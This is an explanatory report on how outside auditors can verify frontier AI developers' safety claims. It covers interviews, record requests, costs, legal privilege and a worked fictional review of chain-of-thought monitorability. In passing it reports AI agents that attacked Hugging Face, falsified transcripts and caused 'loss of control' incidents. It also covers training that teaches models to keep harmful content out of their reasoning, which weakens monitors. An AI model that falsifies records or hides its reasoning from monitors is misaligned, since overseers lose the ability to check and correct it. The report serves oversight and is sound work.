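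Publishing the conditions of an assessment lets readers allow for some of this. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, used it to disclose that it had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. OpenAI had agreed to five, and according to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

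### The October dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three employees, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, did not say that the dismissals were connected to that work.

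Korbak and Balesni connected the firings to their safety work. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

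Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, a letter from the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups.

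OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said that it was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes and that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations. It did not describe the information involved, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

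Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its other employees know only that three colleagues went beyond what was allowed. They can't tell from the public statements what is allowed, so someone invited to an interview with Apollo might reasonably decide to say as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce the fear of speaking to assessors, without discussing the three cases, by telling its staff in writing what they may share with each one.

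### Why employees hold back

Homewood and colleagues divide the reasons employees censor themselves into psychological, organisational and legal ones. Employees may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues. They may also think that speaking up will change nothing. A promise of protection won't persuade these employees, so an auditor would do better to show them problems that a company fixed because of earlier interviews.

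The organisational reasons include pay. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that people may behave dishonestly as a group when they share a reward, and suggest that a model's release or a rise in the company's market value could be such a reward. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, so an engineer who delays a release may cost colleagues money as well as annoy a manager.

OpenAI once used its shares to discourage criticism more directly. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, reported that its exit agreement barred former employees for life from criticising the company. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose vested shares that were probably worth millions of dollars. Altman said that OpenAI removed these clauses in May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI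 models*. Auditors should still ask former employees what they have signed, because they can be valuable witnesses once their managers no longer control their careers.

Employees may worry that talking to a reviewer would breach their confidentiality agreements. The company may worry that a review will show it knew of a danger and failed to act, which could help someone sue it for negligence. This is a practical concern for OpenAI, which California sued in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in some 80 incidents.

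But some people find it easier to talk to an outsider. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management.

### Testing the protections

Random selection prevents managers from choosing the witnesses. It also gives witnesses some protection, because being one of 20 people drawn at random does not suggest that someone has a complaint. Witnesses may still refuse to talk, and they are less protected if managers can see which interviews ran long or which people the auditor asked to meet again. The auditor should therefore give everyone the same length of time and arrange some second meetings at random.

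Private interviews address employees' fear of speaking in front of colleagues and managers. Homewood and colleagues recommend making these interviews "credibly anonymous", which is difficult in an office where badge records, calendars and escorts can reveal who met the auditor. A phone call outside working hours would be better, if the contract allows it. The auditor should also keep names out of its notes, because a government could later demand those names, much as Alabama demanded that OpenAI identify everyone who had raised a concern about testing.

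Anonymity is weakest in small teams. If an auditor reports that "an engineer" described a fault in a grader that only three people worked on, all three are obvious suspects. Surveys can sometimes avoid this by using randomised response. In one version, the auditor asks whether people know of an error in the safety case, and each person privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" regardless, and those who get tails answer truthfully, so the auditor cannot be sure that someone who answered "yes" knows of an error.

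Suppose 40 of a company's 400 technical staff know of an error. If everyone follows the instructions, the auditor should expect about 220 yes answers, compared with 200 if nobody knew. Coin tosses alone would produce 220 or more only about 3% of the time, so that many would be fairly good evidence that some people knew of an error. In a team of ten with one person who knew, the expected number would be 5.5 instead of 5, and chance could easily hide the difference. The method can therefore indicate that a large company has a problem, but it is little help in the small team where the problem probably lies. In a small team, the auditor would do better to treat what it hears as a lead, request a broad set of records that includes the relevant one, and publish what the records show.

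Non-retaliation clauses set a clear standard, but companies and employees can still disagree about motive. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns and affirms their right to report to government agencies. OpenAI has also had an anonymous phone line since April 2024, though reports of possible violations go to its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams. The policy did not prevent the October dispute, because the two sides disagreed about why the employees had lost their jobs.

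A contract between a developer and an auditor could list what employees may discuss and require the company to give written reasons if it dismisses anyone who has recently spoken to the auditor. An independent person could review those reasons in confidence, which would respect the company's wish to keep employment matters private. The auditor would need the right to publish the reviewer's conclusion.

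Whistleblower law gives employees a remedy that does not depend on the company's goodwill, but it may not cover what they tell an auditor. California's SB 53, for example, does not name private auditors among those to whom employees can safely report. An employee's doubt about a grader may also fall short of the serious danger or legal violation that the law covers, even if it would undermine a safety case. Legislators could add authorised auditors to the list, but protecting reports of small doubts is harder because auditors want to hear them before anyone knows whether they matter.

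Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance. These could make interviews less candid, since an engineer whose bonus depends on a clean record has a reason to hide a fault. A company that wanted candid answers would do better to reward people for reporting faults, including their own.

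## What the procedures cost

OpenAI at first declined to give METR a broader set of transcripts on the Hugging Face attack because collecting them would take substantial extra time. Reviews do take up the time of the developer's engineers and lawyers, as well as the auditor's small specialist staff, though a developer can also use the time required as an excuse. A review can also harm the public if it delays a useful product or a needed warning.

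Charnock and colleagues expect the procedures to burden auditors more than developers. Few organisations can do this work, and each embedded assessment takes their staff away from research and from testing other models. Much of what the developer has to do, such as vetting people and issuing laptops, resembles what it does for any new employee. But the auditors also attack the developer's monitoring system, and this can set off false alarms and interrupt real work.

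### What AI reviews have used

Nobody appears to have published a full account of what a review of a frontier developer cost both sides. The available figures measure different things, so they are hard to compare.

Barrett and colleagues estimate that their outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. They describe the effort both as six people working one day a week for three months (about 3.6 person-months) and as 1.5 full-time staff for three months (4.5 person-months). The total includes background reading on safety cases and on the review method, which an experienced team could mostly skip. It leaves out DeepMind's time, but DeepMind had little to do because the reviewers used public documents, so nobody had to negotiate access or redact anything. A review of private documents would probably take more work.

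METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. This is elapsed time; METR does not say how many hours anyone worked. Anthropic sent the final version of its report only two days before METR published, so METR may have spent part of the ten weeks waiting for revisions. The figure excludes METR staff's informal comments on earlier drafts and METR's previous tests of Claude models, which informed its judgement. It also excludes Anthropic's work, including the time it took to complete the checklist and investigate METR's follow-up questions.

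Three investigators planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI but stayed for six, or 18 person-days, and used about $400,000 in API credits. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI dictated the terms and allowed them in for only a few days, so the six days reflect the access they got rather than the time they needed. The 18 person-days exclude their work elsewhere during the four weeks between the first visit and publication. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth and others collected data, but neither side has published how many hours this took.

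METR charged no fee and received the $400,000 in credits free. That comes to about $300 for each of some 1,300 transcripts, although METR also used some of the credits to analyse the message board. The $400,000 may overstate what the computing cost OpenAI, since the price of credits normally includes a margin. On the other hand, OpenAI raised METR's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, which an ordinary customer might not be able to buy.

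### The cost of waiting

None of these three reviews delayed a release, because each began after the model was in use or after the incident had happened. For the same reason, any warning would have come late. Claude Opus 4 had been on sale for five months when METR published its review, and METR's report on OpenAI appeared about six weeks after the attack. A report based on the first visit alone would have come out sooner but missed the transcripts that agents had falsified. If its contract allows, an auditor can issue an urgent warning first and the full report later.

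A review is most likely to delay a release if the auditor starts only when the model is finished. Charnock and colleagues note that auditors can test intermediate versions during training, which need not cause a delay. A standing arrangement also saves both sides the time of agreeing a new contract for each review.

Skipping a review can cause delays too. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had slowed its model development and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". A review that found the weakness first might have saved OpenAI time overall.

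### What litigants spend

Cost data is much better for lawsuits, particularly for documents. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed lawyers in 2009 about civil cases that had recently ended. *Preservation Costs Survey Final Report* (Hubbard, 2014) cites the survey as finding that the median defendant spent $20,000 on discovery. But that figure appears to be the survey's median for a defendant's total litigation costs in cases with some discovery (the plaintiff's was $15,000), so the typical discovery bill was probably smaller.

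Discovery costs far more in large cases. Hubbard also cites a study by the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System (IAALS) that put it at $3.5 million in a "midsize" case, 175 times the survey's median. Most federal lawsuits involve few documents, but a frontier developer has enormous quantities of records, so the larger figure is probably the better guide to the cost of an unrestricted request.

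*Where the Money Goes* (2012), a study by the research organisation RAND, collected data on 57 large cases from eight very large companies. The companies volunteered and chose the cases themselves, so the sample is not representative. At the median, 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents went on reviewing them, mainly to decide which were relevant and which were privileged or confidential. Processing the files took 19% and collecting them 8%. Outside law firms received about 70% of the money.

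The summary of the study has no dollar totals. *Where Does the Money Go?*, a post on the software vendor blog eDiscovery Daily Blog, puts the cost at about $20,000 per gigabyte, while another vendor's account implies about $18,000. Neither figure includes the cost of preserving documents. RAND told the federal rules committees in 2011 that preservation was a significant further expense, and some companies said it exceeded the cost of production.

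If lawyers' reading is the main expense, an auditor can save the developer money by asking for records that lawyers hardly need to read. A grader's log is unlikely to contain legal advice, so a lawyer could check what kind of text it holds and clear a million lines of it much faster than a thousand e-mails between managers.

Sampling can also reduce costs. IAALS's *Allocating the Costs of Discovery* describes a lawsuit in which one party estimated that answering a single document request could cost up to $9.75 million if it didn't sample its backup tapes. The party that produces documents normally pays for the work, but a judge can make the other side pay, which discourages excessive requests. Auditors who pay nothing for a developer's work don't face that deterrent, so they need to limit their own requests.

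### Has AI made documents cheaper to review?

RAND found that the highest speed claimed for human reviewers was about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. Fast reviewers are also inconsistent. In one study that RAND cites, seven teams of lawyers with the same training and instructions examined 28,000 documents, sorted into 12,000 groups. One team judged 23% of the groups relevant, while another team judged 54% relevant.

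In 2012 the most promising alternative was predictive coding. Lawyers label a sample of documents, software uses the labels to score the rest, and the lawyers correct the software until the scores stabilize. One early study suggested that predictive coding would have saved about 80% of lawyers' review hours, not counting the vendor's fee. None of the eight companies RAND studied was using it for review.

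Software does not seem to have drastically changed the costs of discovery over the following decade. GW Law's *Discovery Cost Projections*, an undated draft that discusses prices up to 2020, attributes about 68% of costs to review and production, 19% to processing and 13% to collection. If review had become far cheaper, its share should have fallen further, unless the other costs fell too or companies spent the savings on reviewing more documents.

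Language models may have changed this. In 2024, researchers at Onit, a legal software company, reported that language models could review contracts for 99.97% less than people charged. Onit has a commercial interest in the result, and checking a contract for known issues is easier than searching a developer's records for an unknown problem.

METR's work at OpenAI is a more relevant test. A transcript of two million tokens contains roughly 1.5 million words. A speed reader would need 25 hours to read it at 1,000 words a minute and, by RAND's account, would take in only about half. Reading 1,300 such transcripts would take about 16 working years and, at $100 an hour, cost over $3 million. METR's agents did their analysis for about an eighth of that in credits, but they made errors that METR thought a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided, and the investigators still had to check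 what they could.

### Privilege and the Capital One report

Handing over a document can expose a company to legal costs far greater than the cost of finding it. If a company waives privilege by showing an auditor its lawyer's advice, someone suing the company can demand to see that advice too.

A separate rule protects "work product", meaning material that a company or its lawyers prepare because of litigation. This protection is harder to lose. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical kept it despite showing documents to its financial auditor, Deloitte, because Deloitte was not Dow's adversary. An AI developer might make the same argument about METR, but the rule would not cover most safety records, since developers create them to build and run models.

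Capital One, an American bank, lost an argument of this kind. In 2019 it discovered that a hacker had obtained data on about 100 million people in the United States. Its law firm had the security consultancy Mandiant investigate, and customers suing the bank asked for Mandiant's report. Capital One argued that the report was protected as work product, but in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to produce it, reasoning that the bank would have needed a similar report for business purposes even without a lawsuit. Mandiant already had a contract for such work, and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

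A developer that commissions a review after an incident would have trouble distinguishing its case from Capital One's, because the developer would need to know what went wrong even if nobody sued. Publishing a redacted report does not remove the risk. California, for example, is suing OpenAI and could ask for METR's private report to the company.

Charnock and colleagues worry that voluntary reviews could expose developers who cooperate to legal risks that developers who refuse would avoid. They suggest that contracts require auditors to tell the developer about any legal demand for the auditors' records, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Confidentiality would limit who saw the material, but a plaintiff might still be able to use it.

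The developer's legal risk depends partly on what the auditor asks for. A plaintiff can generally demand training logs whether or not an auditor has seen them, so sharing them adds little risk. An answer to a questionnaire is a new document, which a plaintiff could quote against the developer. An interview also creates a new record if the auditor takes notes. Auditors can reduce the legal risk of all three procedures by asking what happened, not what the developer's lawyers thought about it.

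### Protecting trade secrets

A developer also risks having its secrets leak through the auditor. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In the March incident, attackers stole a key to its account for publicly available AI models and used it for three weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* says the model developer had supplied the credits free. METR therefore had no bill to alert it and could not set a spending limit.

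In May, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR had accidentally loaded sensitive model data into a database that outsiders could have reached through a bug in its public transcript viewer. An independent researcher reported the bug, and the attackers do not appear to have found it. METR (2026) believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead and is adding more security staff, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. These salaries are part of the cost of auditing, though no single review's budget would include them.

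Secure rooms reduce the risk by keeping the data on the developer's premises, as OpenAI did when authors' lawyers inspected its training data. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. But investigators can't go back to the evidence when writing their report. METR added one story to its OpenAI report after leaving the building, and could not confirm whether the agent in the story had gone through with a risky experiment.

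Escorts can keep visitors away from unrelated work, but they use staff time. Escorting METR for its six days at OpenAI would have taken one employee about 48 hours. Developers can also screen visitors' notes before the visitors leave.

Evaluators will still remember what they have learned, whichever of these measures are used. Cooling-off periods address this by making people wait before they take certain jobs. US law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work with a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar wait before an evaluator joins one of the developer's competitors. They argue that with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor directly. But a long wait would make the job less attractive, and auditors are already short of qualified people.

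Auditors can also ask for less material. Charnock and colleagues, citing Apollo Research, say that the tasks used to train a model are sensitive mainly in bulk. A random sample may therefore tell an auditor a good deal about how the developer trains its models without giving a competitor much to copy.

### A budget for one review

An auditor planning a review might request 5,000 ordinary documents, ask 25 written questions and interview ten people. The hours in this table are assumptions, because no measured figures for each procedure seem to exist.

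| Procedure | Developer's hours | Auditor's hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 documents | 160: 40 to find and export them, 100 for lawyers to check them at 50 an hour, 20 to redact and log them | 180: 10 to draft the request, 100 for a first reading at 50 an hour, 50 to study 200 documents for 15 minutes each, 20 to write up | 340 |
| 25 written questions | 200: for each question, 6 to research the answer and 2 for lawyers and managers to approve it | 75: for each question, 1 to draft it and 2 to check the answer | 275 |
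| Ten interviews | 60: for each interview, 3 for the employee (half of it preparation), 2 for a lawyer to prepare them, 1 for scheduling | 120: for each interview, 4 to prepare, 3 for two interviewers to attend for 90 minutes, 5 to write up and check | 180 |
| All three | 420 | 375 | 795 |

At $300 an hour, the total would be about $240,000, well below the value of the credits METR used at OpenAI. The budget leaves out computing, contracts, secure offices, travel, and negotiations over the published report.

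Documents take the most time here and interviews the least, but the ranking depends on the volume of each. Each extra document takes about three minutes of the two sides' combined time, each extra question 11 hours and each extra interview 18 hours, so one interview takes as much time as about 360 documents. The 22 random interviews that gave a 90% chance of revealing an error in the earlier example would take 396 hours, which would make interviews the most time-consuming procedure.

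The ranking depends most on how long the developer takes to research an answer. If just two of the 25 questions took 40 hours each instead of six, perhaps because someone had to check every training run, the written questions would take 343 hours in total, more than the documents. An auditor could ask the developer for a time estimate before insisting on an answer to a question like this.

Better software would change the ranking in the other direction. If it saved 80% of the time spent on the lawyers' check and the auditor's first reading, the documents would take 180 hours, the same as the interviews. The 180 hours for documents does not include the time needed to check the software's work.

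Formal depositions would also take much more time than interviews. If each of the ten depositions lasted seven hours and a company lawyer attended, they would take 415 hours of work, even without a court reporter.

The developer and the auditor may prefer different procedures because each procedure divides the work between them differently. The developer does almost three-quarters of the work on written questions, while the auditor does two-thirds of the work on interviews. An auditor with little money may therefore send too many questions, and a developer that complains about the work a questionnaire takes might save time by offering interviews instead.

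### Spending in proportion to the claim

US courts limit the cost of discovery through Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires discovery to be "proportional to the needs of the case". The rule lists six factors for judges to consider, and each has a rough counterpart in an audit.

| Factor in the rule | Question for an auditor |
|---|---|
| Importance of the issues at stake | How serious is the harm that the safety case is meant to rule out? |
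| Amount of money in dispute | How much could it cost if the assumption is false? |
| Each side's access to the information | Can the auditor find out without the developer's help? |
| Each side's resources | Can the developer and the auditor spare the staff? |
| Importance of the discovery in resolving the issues | Would a different answer change the conclusion? |
| Whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit | Would a cheaper request answer the question just as well? |

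A committee note on the rule accepts that the side with more information will usually bear more of the burden, and in an audit that side is nearly always the developer.

Load-bearing assumptions deserve most of the auditor's effort because the safety case fails if any of them is false. The auditor first has to identify them. METR recommended that Anthropic's risk reports spell out which evidence is critical, so that readers can see what would change the conclusion. If the developer listed this evidence in its first draft, the auditor could plan its requests around the list but would still have to check that the list was complete.

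Barrett and colleagues apply a similar principle from safety engineering. They judge how rigorous a safety case needs to be by how severe the possible harm is, how many people or systems are exposed to it, and how easily someone could control it. A model that only one research team uses might need less scrutiny than the same model running throughout Google.

Proportionality can also be a reason to drop a test. In 2025 METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own dataset of AI misbehaviour. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, METR decided against the test because the monitors were meant to detect different behaviour, so it would have learned little from the results.

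A simple calculation can help when it is unclear whether a check is worth its cost. If there is a 5% chance that an assumption is false, and a check would reveal the error half the time, the check has a 2.5% chance of finding something. At $300 an hour, a 50-hour check costs $15,000, so it pays for itself if finding the error would be worth more than $600,000. Even if a false assumption had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 billion loss, finding it in time to prevent that loss would be worth $1 million on average.

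By this reckoning, checking the load-bearing assumptions of a safety case about catastrophic harm will nearly always be worth the money. Time is a tighter limit. Three auditors with ten working days have 240 hours, but the illustrative review would take them 375. GW Law's draft suggests plotting each source of documents on a grid by its priority and the burden of obtaining it, which would help the auditors decide what to cut. Asking for only the 1,000 documents closest to the load-bearing assumptions would save 120 hours. If the auditors also dropped two of the ten interviews, they could keep all 25 questions and finish with nine hours to spare.

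## Combining the three methods to check one claim

Documents, written questions and interviews are more useful when an auditor applies all three to the same claim, because the findings from each can help the auditor decide what to ask for next. Only an assumption that the safety case depends on would justify the work of using all three. The example below uses a fictional developer and review, but the error in it resembles those that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed. The developer's safety case relies on monitors that read the model's reasoning, and it states that "no reward was applied to the model's reasoning during training".

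### What the claim depends on

Taken literally, the claim is only about reinforcement learning. But the safety case depends on the reasoning being monitorable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as deception. Training can reduce monitorability even if it doesn't directly reward or penalise the reasoning.

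Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows what can go wrong. The technical error that gave reward code access to the model's reasoning affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. Filters with access to reasoning also helped choose some of the transcripts for fine-tuning. Mythos Preview was also trained on transcripts from earlier models, in a chain going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Only the reward-code error would make the fictional claim false as worded, but the filters and the training on earlier models' transcripts could also make the reasoning less candid.

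Another concern in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the output that earns the reward, so habits that training encourages in the output may spread to the reasoning. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning at current scales doesn't seem to reduce monitorability much, though this is a developer's own finding. Checking the developer's records would not settle whether habits spread this way, so the auditor asks the developer to address the question in the safety case and concentrates on who or what read the reasoning.

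### The request for records

The auditor begins with this request:

> Please provide:
>
> 1. the configuration of every reward function and grader used to train the released model, including the template that assembles each grader's input;
> 2. the change history of those files, with the date, author and reason for each change;
> 3. the rules of every filter that selected transcripts for fine-tuning, and a description of the text each filter could access;
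> 4. the exact text that graders received in 100 training episodes, which we will choose at random from your list.
>
> If you withhold anything, please tell us what it is and why.

The last item is based on a suggestion by Redwood Research, which thought that an inspector who knew to look for reasoning would probably have caught the error that affected Mythos Preview by inspecting 100 random inputs. Redwood speculated that many teams at Anthropic had built training environments and that nobody was responsible for checking them all for this mistake. If so, each team could have described its own work honestly without knowing about a fault in another team's.

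The fictional developer provides everything. According to the final configuration, graders receive only the model's answers, and none of the 100 inputs contains reasoning. But the change history has an unexplained entry from 21 March that reads "office grader: restore old input template". The auditor cannot tell what the replaced template contained and puts the chance that the claim is false at 20%.

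### The written question

The auditor can now ask about that entry:

> During any training that contributed to the released model, did any reward function or grader receive any of the model's reasoning? On 21 March somebody restored an old input template for the office-task grader. What text did the template it replaced include, and on which dates was that template in use? Did any training done with that template contribute to the released model? Please say who checked and which records they used.

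The developer replies that no grader received reasoning in any training that contributed to the released model. It says that the replaced template was experimental and that it discarded the training done with that template. The head of post-training checked the final configuration files.

The answer confirms the claim but omits the dates and the contents of the template. The final configuration files also cannot show what happened in March. The auditor must follow up but waits until after the interviews so that the engineers don't learn beforehand which point is in doubt.

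### The interviews

While the developer was preparing its answer, the auditor drew ten names at random from the people who had worked on the training code. It now interviews them privately. None of them has seen the answer, and each gets the same opening questions:

> - Which training runs did you work on, and what did you do?
> - What text did the graders in those runs receive? How do you know?
> - Did that change at any point? What happened next?
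> - Who would know more about this than you?

The interviewer shows them the entry from 21 March only after they have answered these questions.

Nine of the engineers know of no grader that received reasoning. The tenth, who maintained the office tasks, says that for about a week in March the office grader received whole transcripts, including the reasoning, because somebody had reused a template from a debugging tool. When a colleague noticed, "we rolled back and carried on".

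### Reconciling the two accounts

The developer says it discarded the training, whereas the engineer says the team continued training. Both could be right. Rolling back means returning to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and discarding the training done since. If the team returned to a checkpoint from before the template changed, none of the affected training is in the released model. The engineer, who did not choose the checkpoint, assumes the team did so.

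The auditor therefore makes one more request:

> Please provide the record showing which checkpoint training resumed from on 21 March and when that checkpoint was saved. Please also provide the entry that introduced the replaced template.

The auditor could not easily have known at the start that it would need the checkpoint record. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators any additional information they request, or tell them the specific reason for refusing. If the agreement had covered only a fixed list of documents, the review could have ended here.

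The records show that the template changed on 14 March and that training resumed from a checkpoint saved on 17 March, so the released model still includes three days of training with the wrong template. A search of the grader's logs finds reasoning in 12,000 of the 2 million training episodes behind the model, or 0.6%, so the claim is false. The sample of 100 inputs had a 55% chance of missing every one of these episodes. Nobody lied; the head of post-training had heard that the team "rolled back" and assumed that this removed everything.

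The auditor still has to find out how much the exposure matters. Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and rerunning the reward function. If the scores change by more than their normal variation, the reasoning affected the reward. The auditor could also use OpenAI's open-source monitorability tests.

Reassuring results would still leave some doubt. When OpenAI investigated its accidental grading, it found no easily measured effect on rewards, and its monitorability score stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's reviewer said this removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the affected models. But the grader could have penalised something rare, such as an admission of misaligned goals, without visibly changing either measure.

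The fictional developer replaces its claim with a narrower one: "Graders received the model's reasoning in about 0.6% of reinforcement learning episodes, all of them office tasks, between 14 and 17 March." It now has to argue that its monitors still work despite this.

### How far belief should move

The auditor decides how much weight to give an answer by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a developer would confirm a true claim 95% of the time and a false one 70% of the time. The 70% is high because companies can confirm false claims in good faith, much as Anthropic at first told METR that training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning was negligible. Ten independent interviews would produce no contradiction 98% of the time if the claim were true and 35% of the time if it were false. The 35% comes from the earlier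 interview calculation, which assumes that a fifth of staff know of the error and half of those would mention it.

The table applies these assumptions to 1,000 similar claims, of which 200 are false. The last three rows are alternative outcomes after a written confirmation.

| Evidence | False claims remaining | True claims remaining | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 200 | 800 | 20% |
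| Written confirmation | 140 | 760 | 16% |
| Ten independent interviews, no contradiction | 49 | 745 | 6% |
| Ten company-chosen witnesses, no contradiction | 112 | 745 | 13% |
| Ten independent interviews, at least one contradiction | 91 | 15 | 86% |

The written confirmation barely changes the auditor's estimate, because the auditor would probably have received it whether or not the claim was true. The interviews change the estimate more, because they would often have turned up a contradiction if the claim were false. In the fictional review, the tenth engineer's account raises the estimate from 16% to 86%. The estimate stays below 100% because the engineer might have misremembered, so the auditor checks the checkpoint record.

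Testimony from witnesses the company chose justifies a smaller change in the estimate, since the company may leave out people who know of an error. The table uses an assumed 80% chance that these witnesses would not contradict the claim even if it were false. If the company left out everyone who knew of an error, the estimate would stay at 16%.

Even the 6% is optimistic, because it depends on a fifth of staff knowing about any error. Suppose instead that in 100 of the 200 false claims, nobody at the company knows of the error. Companies would confirm those claims as readily as true ones, and clean interviews would be just as likely. To keep the overall confirmation rate for false claims at 70%, assume that companies confirm 45% of the false claims where some staff know of the error. After a confirmation and ten clean interviews, about 109 false claims would remain, including 93 where nobody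 knows of the error. The chance that the claim is false would then be about 13%, and more interviews would hardly reduce it.

### Which method should come first

Reading documents first lets the auditor ask more specific questions. Without the change history, the auditor could not have asked about 21 March, and a broader question would probably have received a general denial. The interviewer would also have had nothing to show engineers who had forgotten the episode.

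However, interviewing staff late gives an official account time to form. The head of post-training has to ask colleagues what happened in order to answer the written question. Within days, several engineers may have heard that the company discarded the March training, and the engineer who maintained the office tasks might repeat this instead of saying that the team carried on.

There is little evidence for this concern. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's follow-up had put pressure on the five survey respondents who changed their answers. In 2025 METR interviewed an Anthropic employee after the company had completed its checklist, so the employee could have heard the discussions that produced the answers, even without reading them.

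A reasonable compromise is to read the change history, interview a few of the people closest to the work, and then send the written question. The auditor can interview others while the company prepares its answer, then return to anyone whose account conflicts with that answer. This takes some extra time, since a few people will have to talk to the auditor twice.

The best order also depends on the claim. Early interviews add little if the claim concerns a number that nobody would remember. But if it concerns whether staff objected to a decision, the auditor should interview them before managers discuss it with them.

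### When the auditor has to test or recompute

Interviews can't reveal an error that nobody knows about, but the auditor can find one by inspecting the inputs the graders received. The number of inputs the auditor needs to inspect depends on how common the error is.

| Share of episodes in which the grader saw reasoning | Chance that 100 random inputs reveal it | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
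| 8%, as for Mythos Preview | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 0.6%, as in the fictional review | 45% | About 500 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

An error can realistically affect only a very small share of samples. Redwood Research notes that an earlier error at Anthropic affected less than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6, but that the affected samples were concentrated near the end of training and could still have influenced the model's behaviour. An auditor should therefore take extra samples from the end of training, or have software search every input for reasoning.

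Some claims depend on a calculation, which the auditor would have to repeat. In 2025, for example, METR could not directly verify the increase in effective compute behind Opus 4. Anthropic had explained how it estimated its "compute multipliers", which represent gains from better training methods. It had also told METR whether Opus 4's final score on the coding test SWE-Bench fitted the trend from early in reinforcement learning.

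Staff answers alone are not enough to verify a claim. Suppose a developer says it used three times as much computing power as before and that better methods doubled the value of each unit, so effective compute increased sixfold. An auditor could check the threefold increase against records of computer use. But the twofold gain comes from experiments, and engineers may all have read it in the same spreadsheet. If the true gain were fourfold, effective compute would have increased twelvefold, and ten honest engineers could still report a sixfold increase. To verify the gain from better methods, the auditor would have to reanalyse the raw results or train small models with the old and new methods. METR at least had its own measurements of Opus 4 on software tasks, so it did not have to rely on Anthropic's estimate alone to judge the model's ability.

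Staff sometimes can't share the reason for a belief. OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that one worrying scenario about the accidental grading was unlikely, but could not share why. The reviewer describes three ways to handle a missing explanation: assume the best, ignore claims the company doesn't support, or assume that the company reports evidence selectively. OpenAI's analysis looked very reasonable under the most generous assumption and unconvincing under the harshest. When a safety case depends on an assumption, an auditor should at least ignore unsupported claims about it, and should test or recompute whatever it can.

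### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below. The costs are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Documents | Access to staff | Duration and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Formal written statements, including attestations about training; limited non-public information about one system | Interviews with key staff about governance and reporting lines | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 |
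| AAL-2, moderate | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, and samples of training and testing logs | Interviews across safety, security, policy and product | Months; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Comprehensive evidence for safety cases, detailed logs, training data and relevant internal communications | Interviews with all relevant staff | Several years; several million dollars a year |
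| AAL-4, very high | As for AAL-3, with tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure | Interviews at short notice, with several independent audit teams having full access to the organisation | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so in the fictional review one might have stopped at the written confirmation, when there was still a 16% chance that the claim was false.

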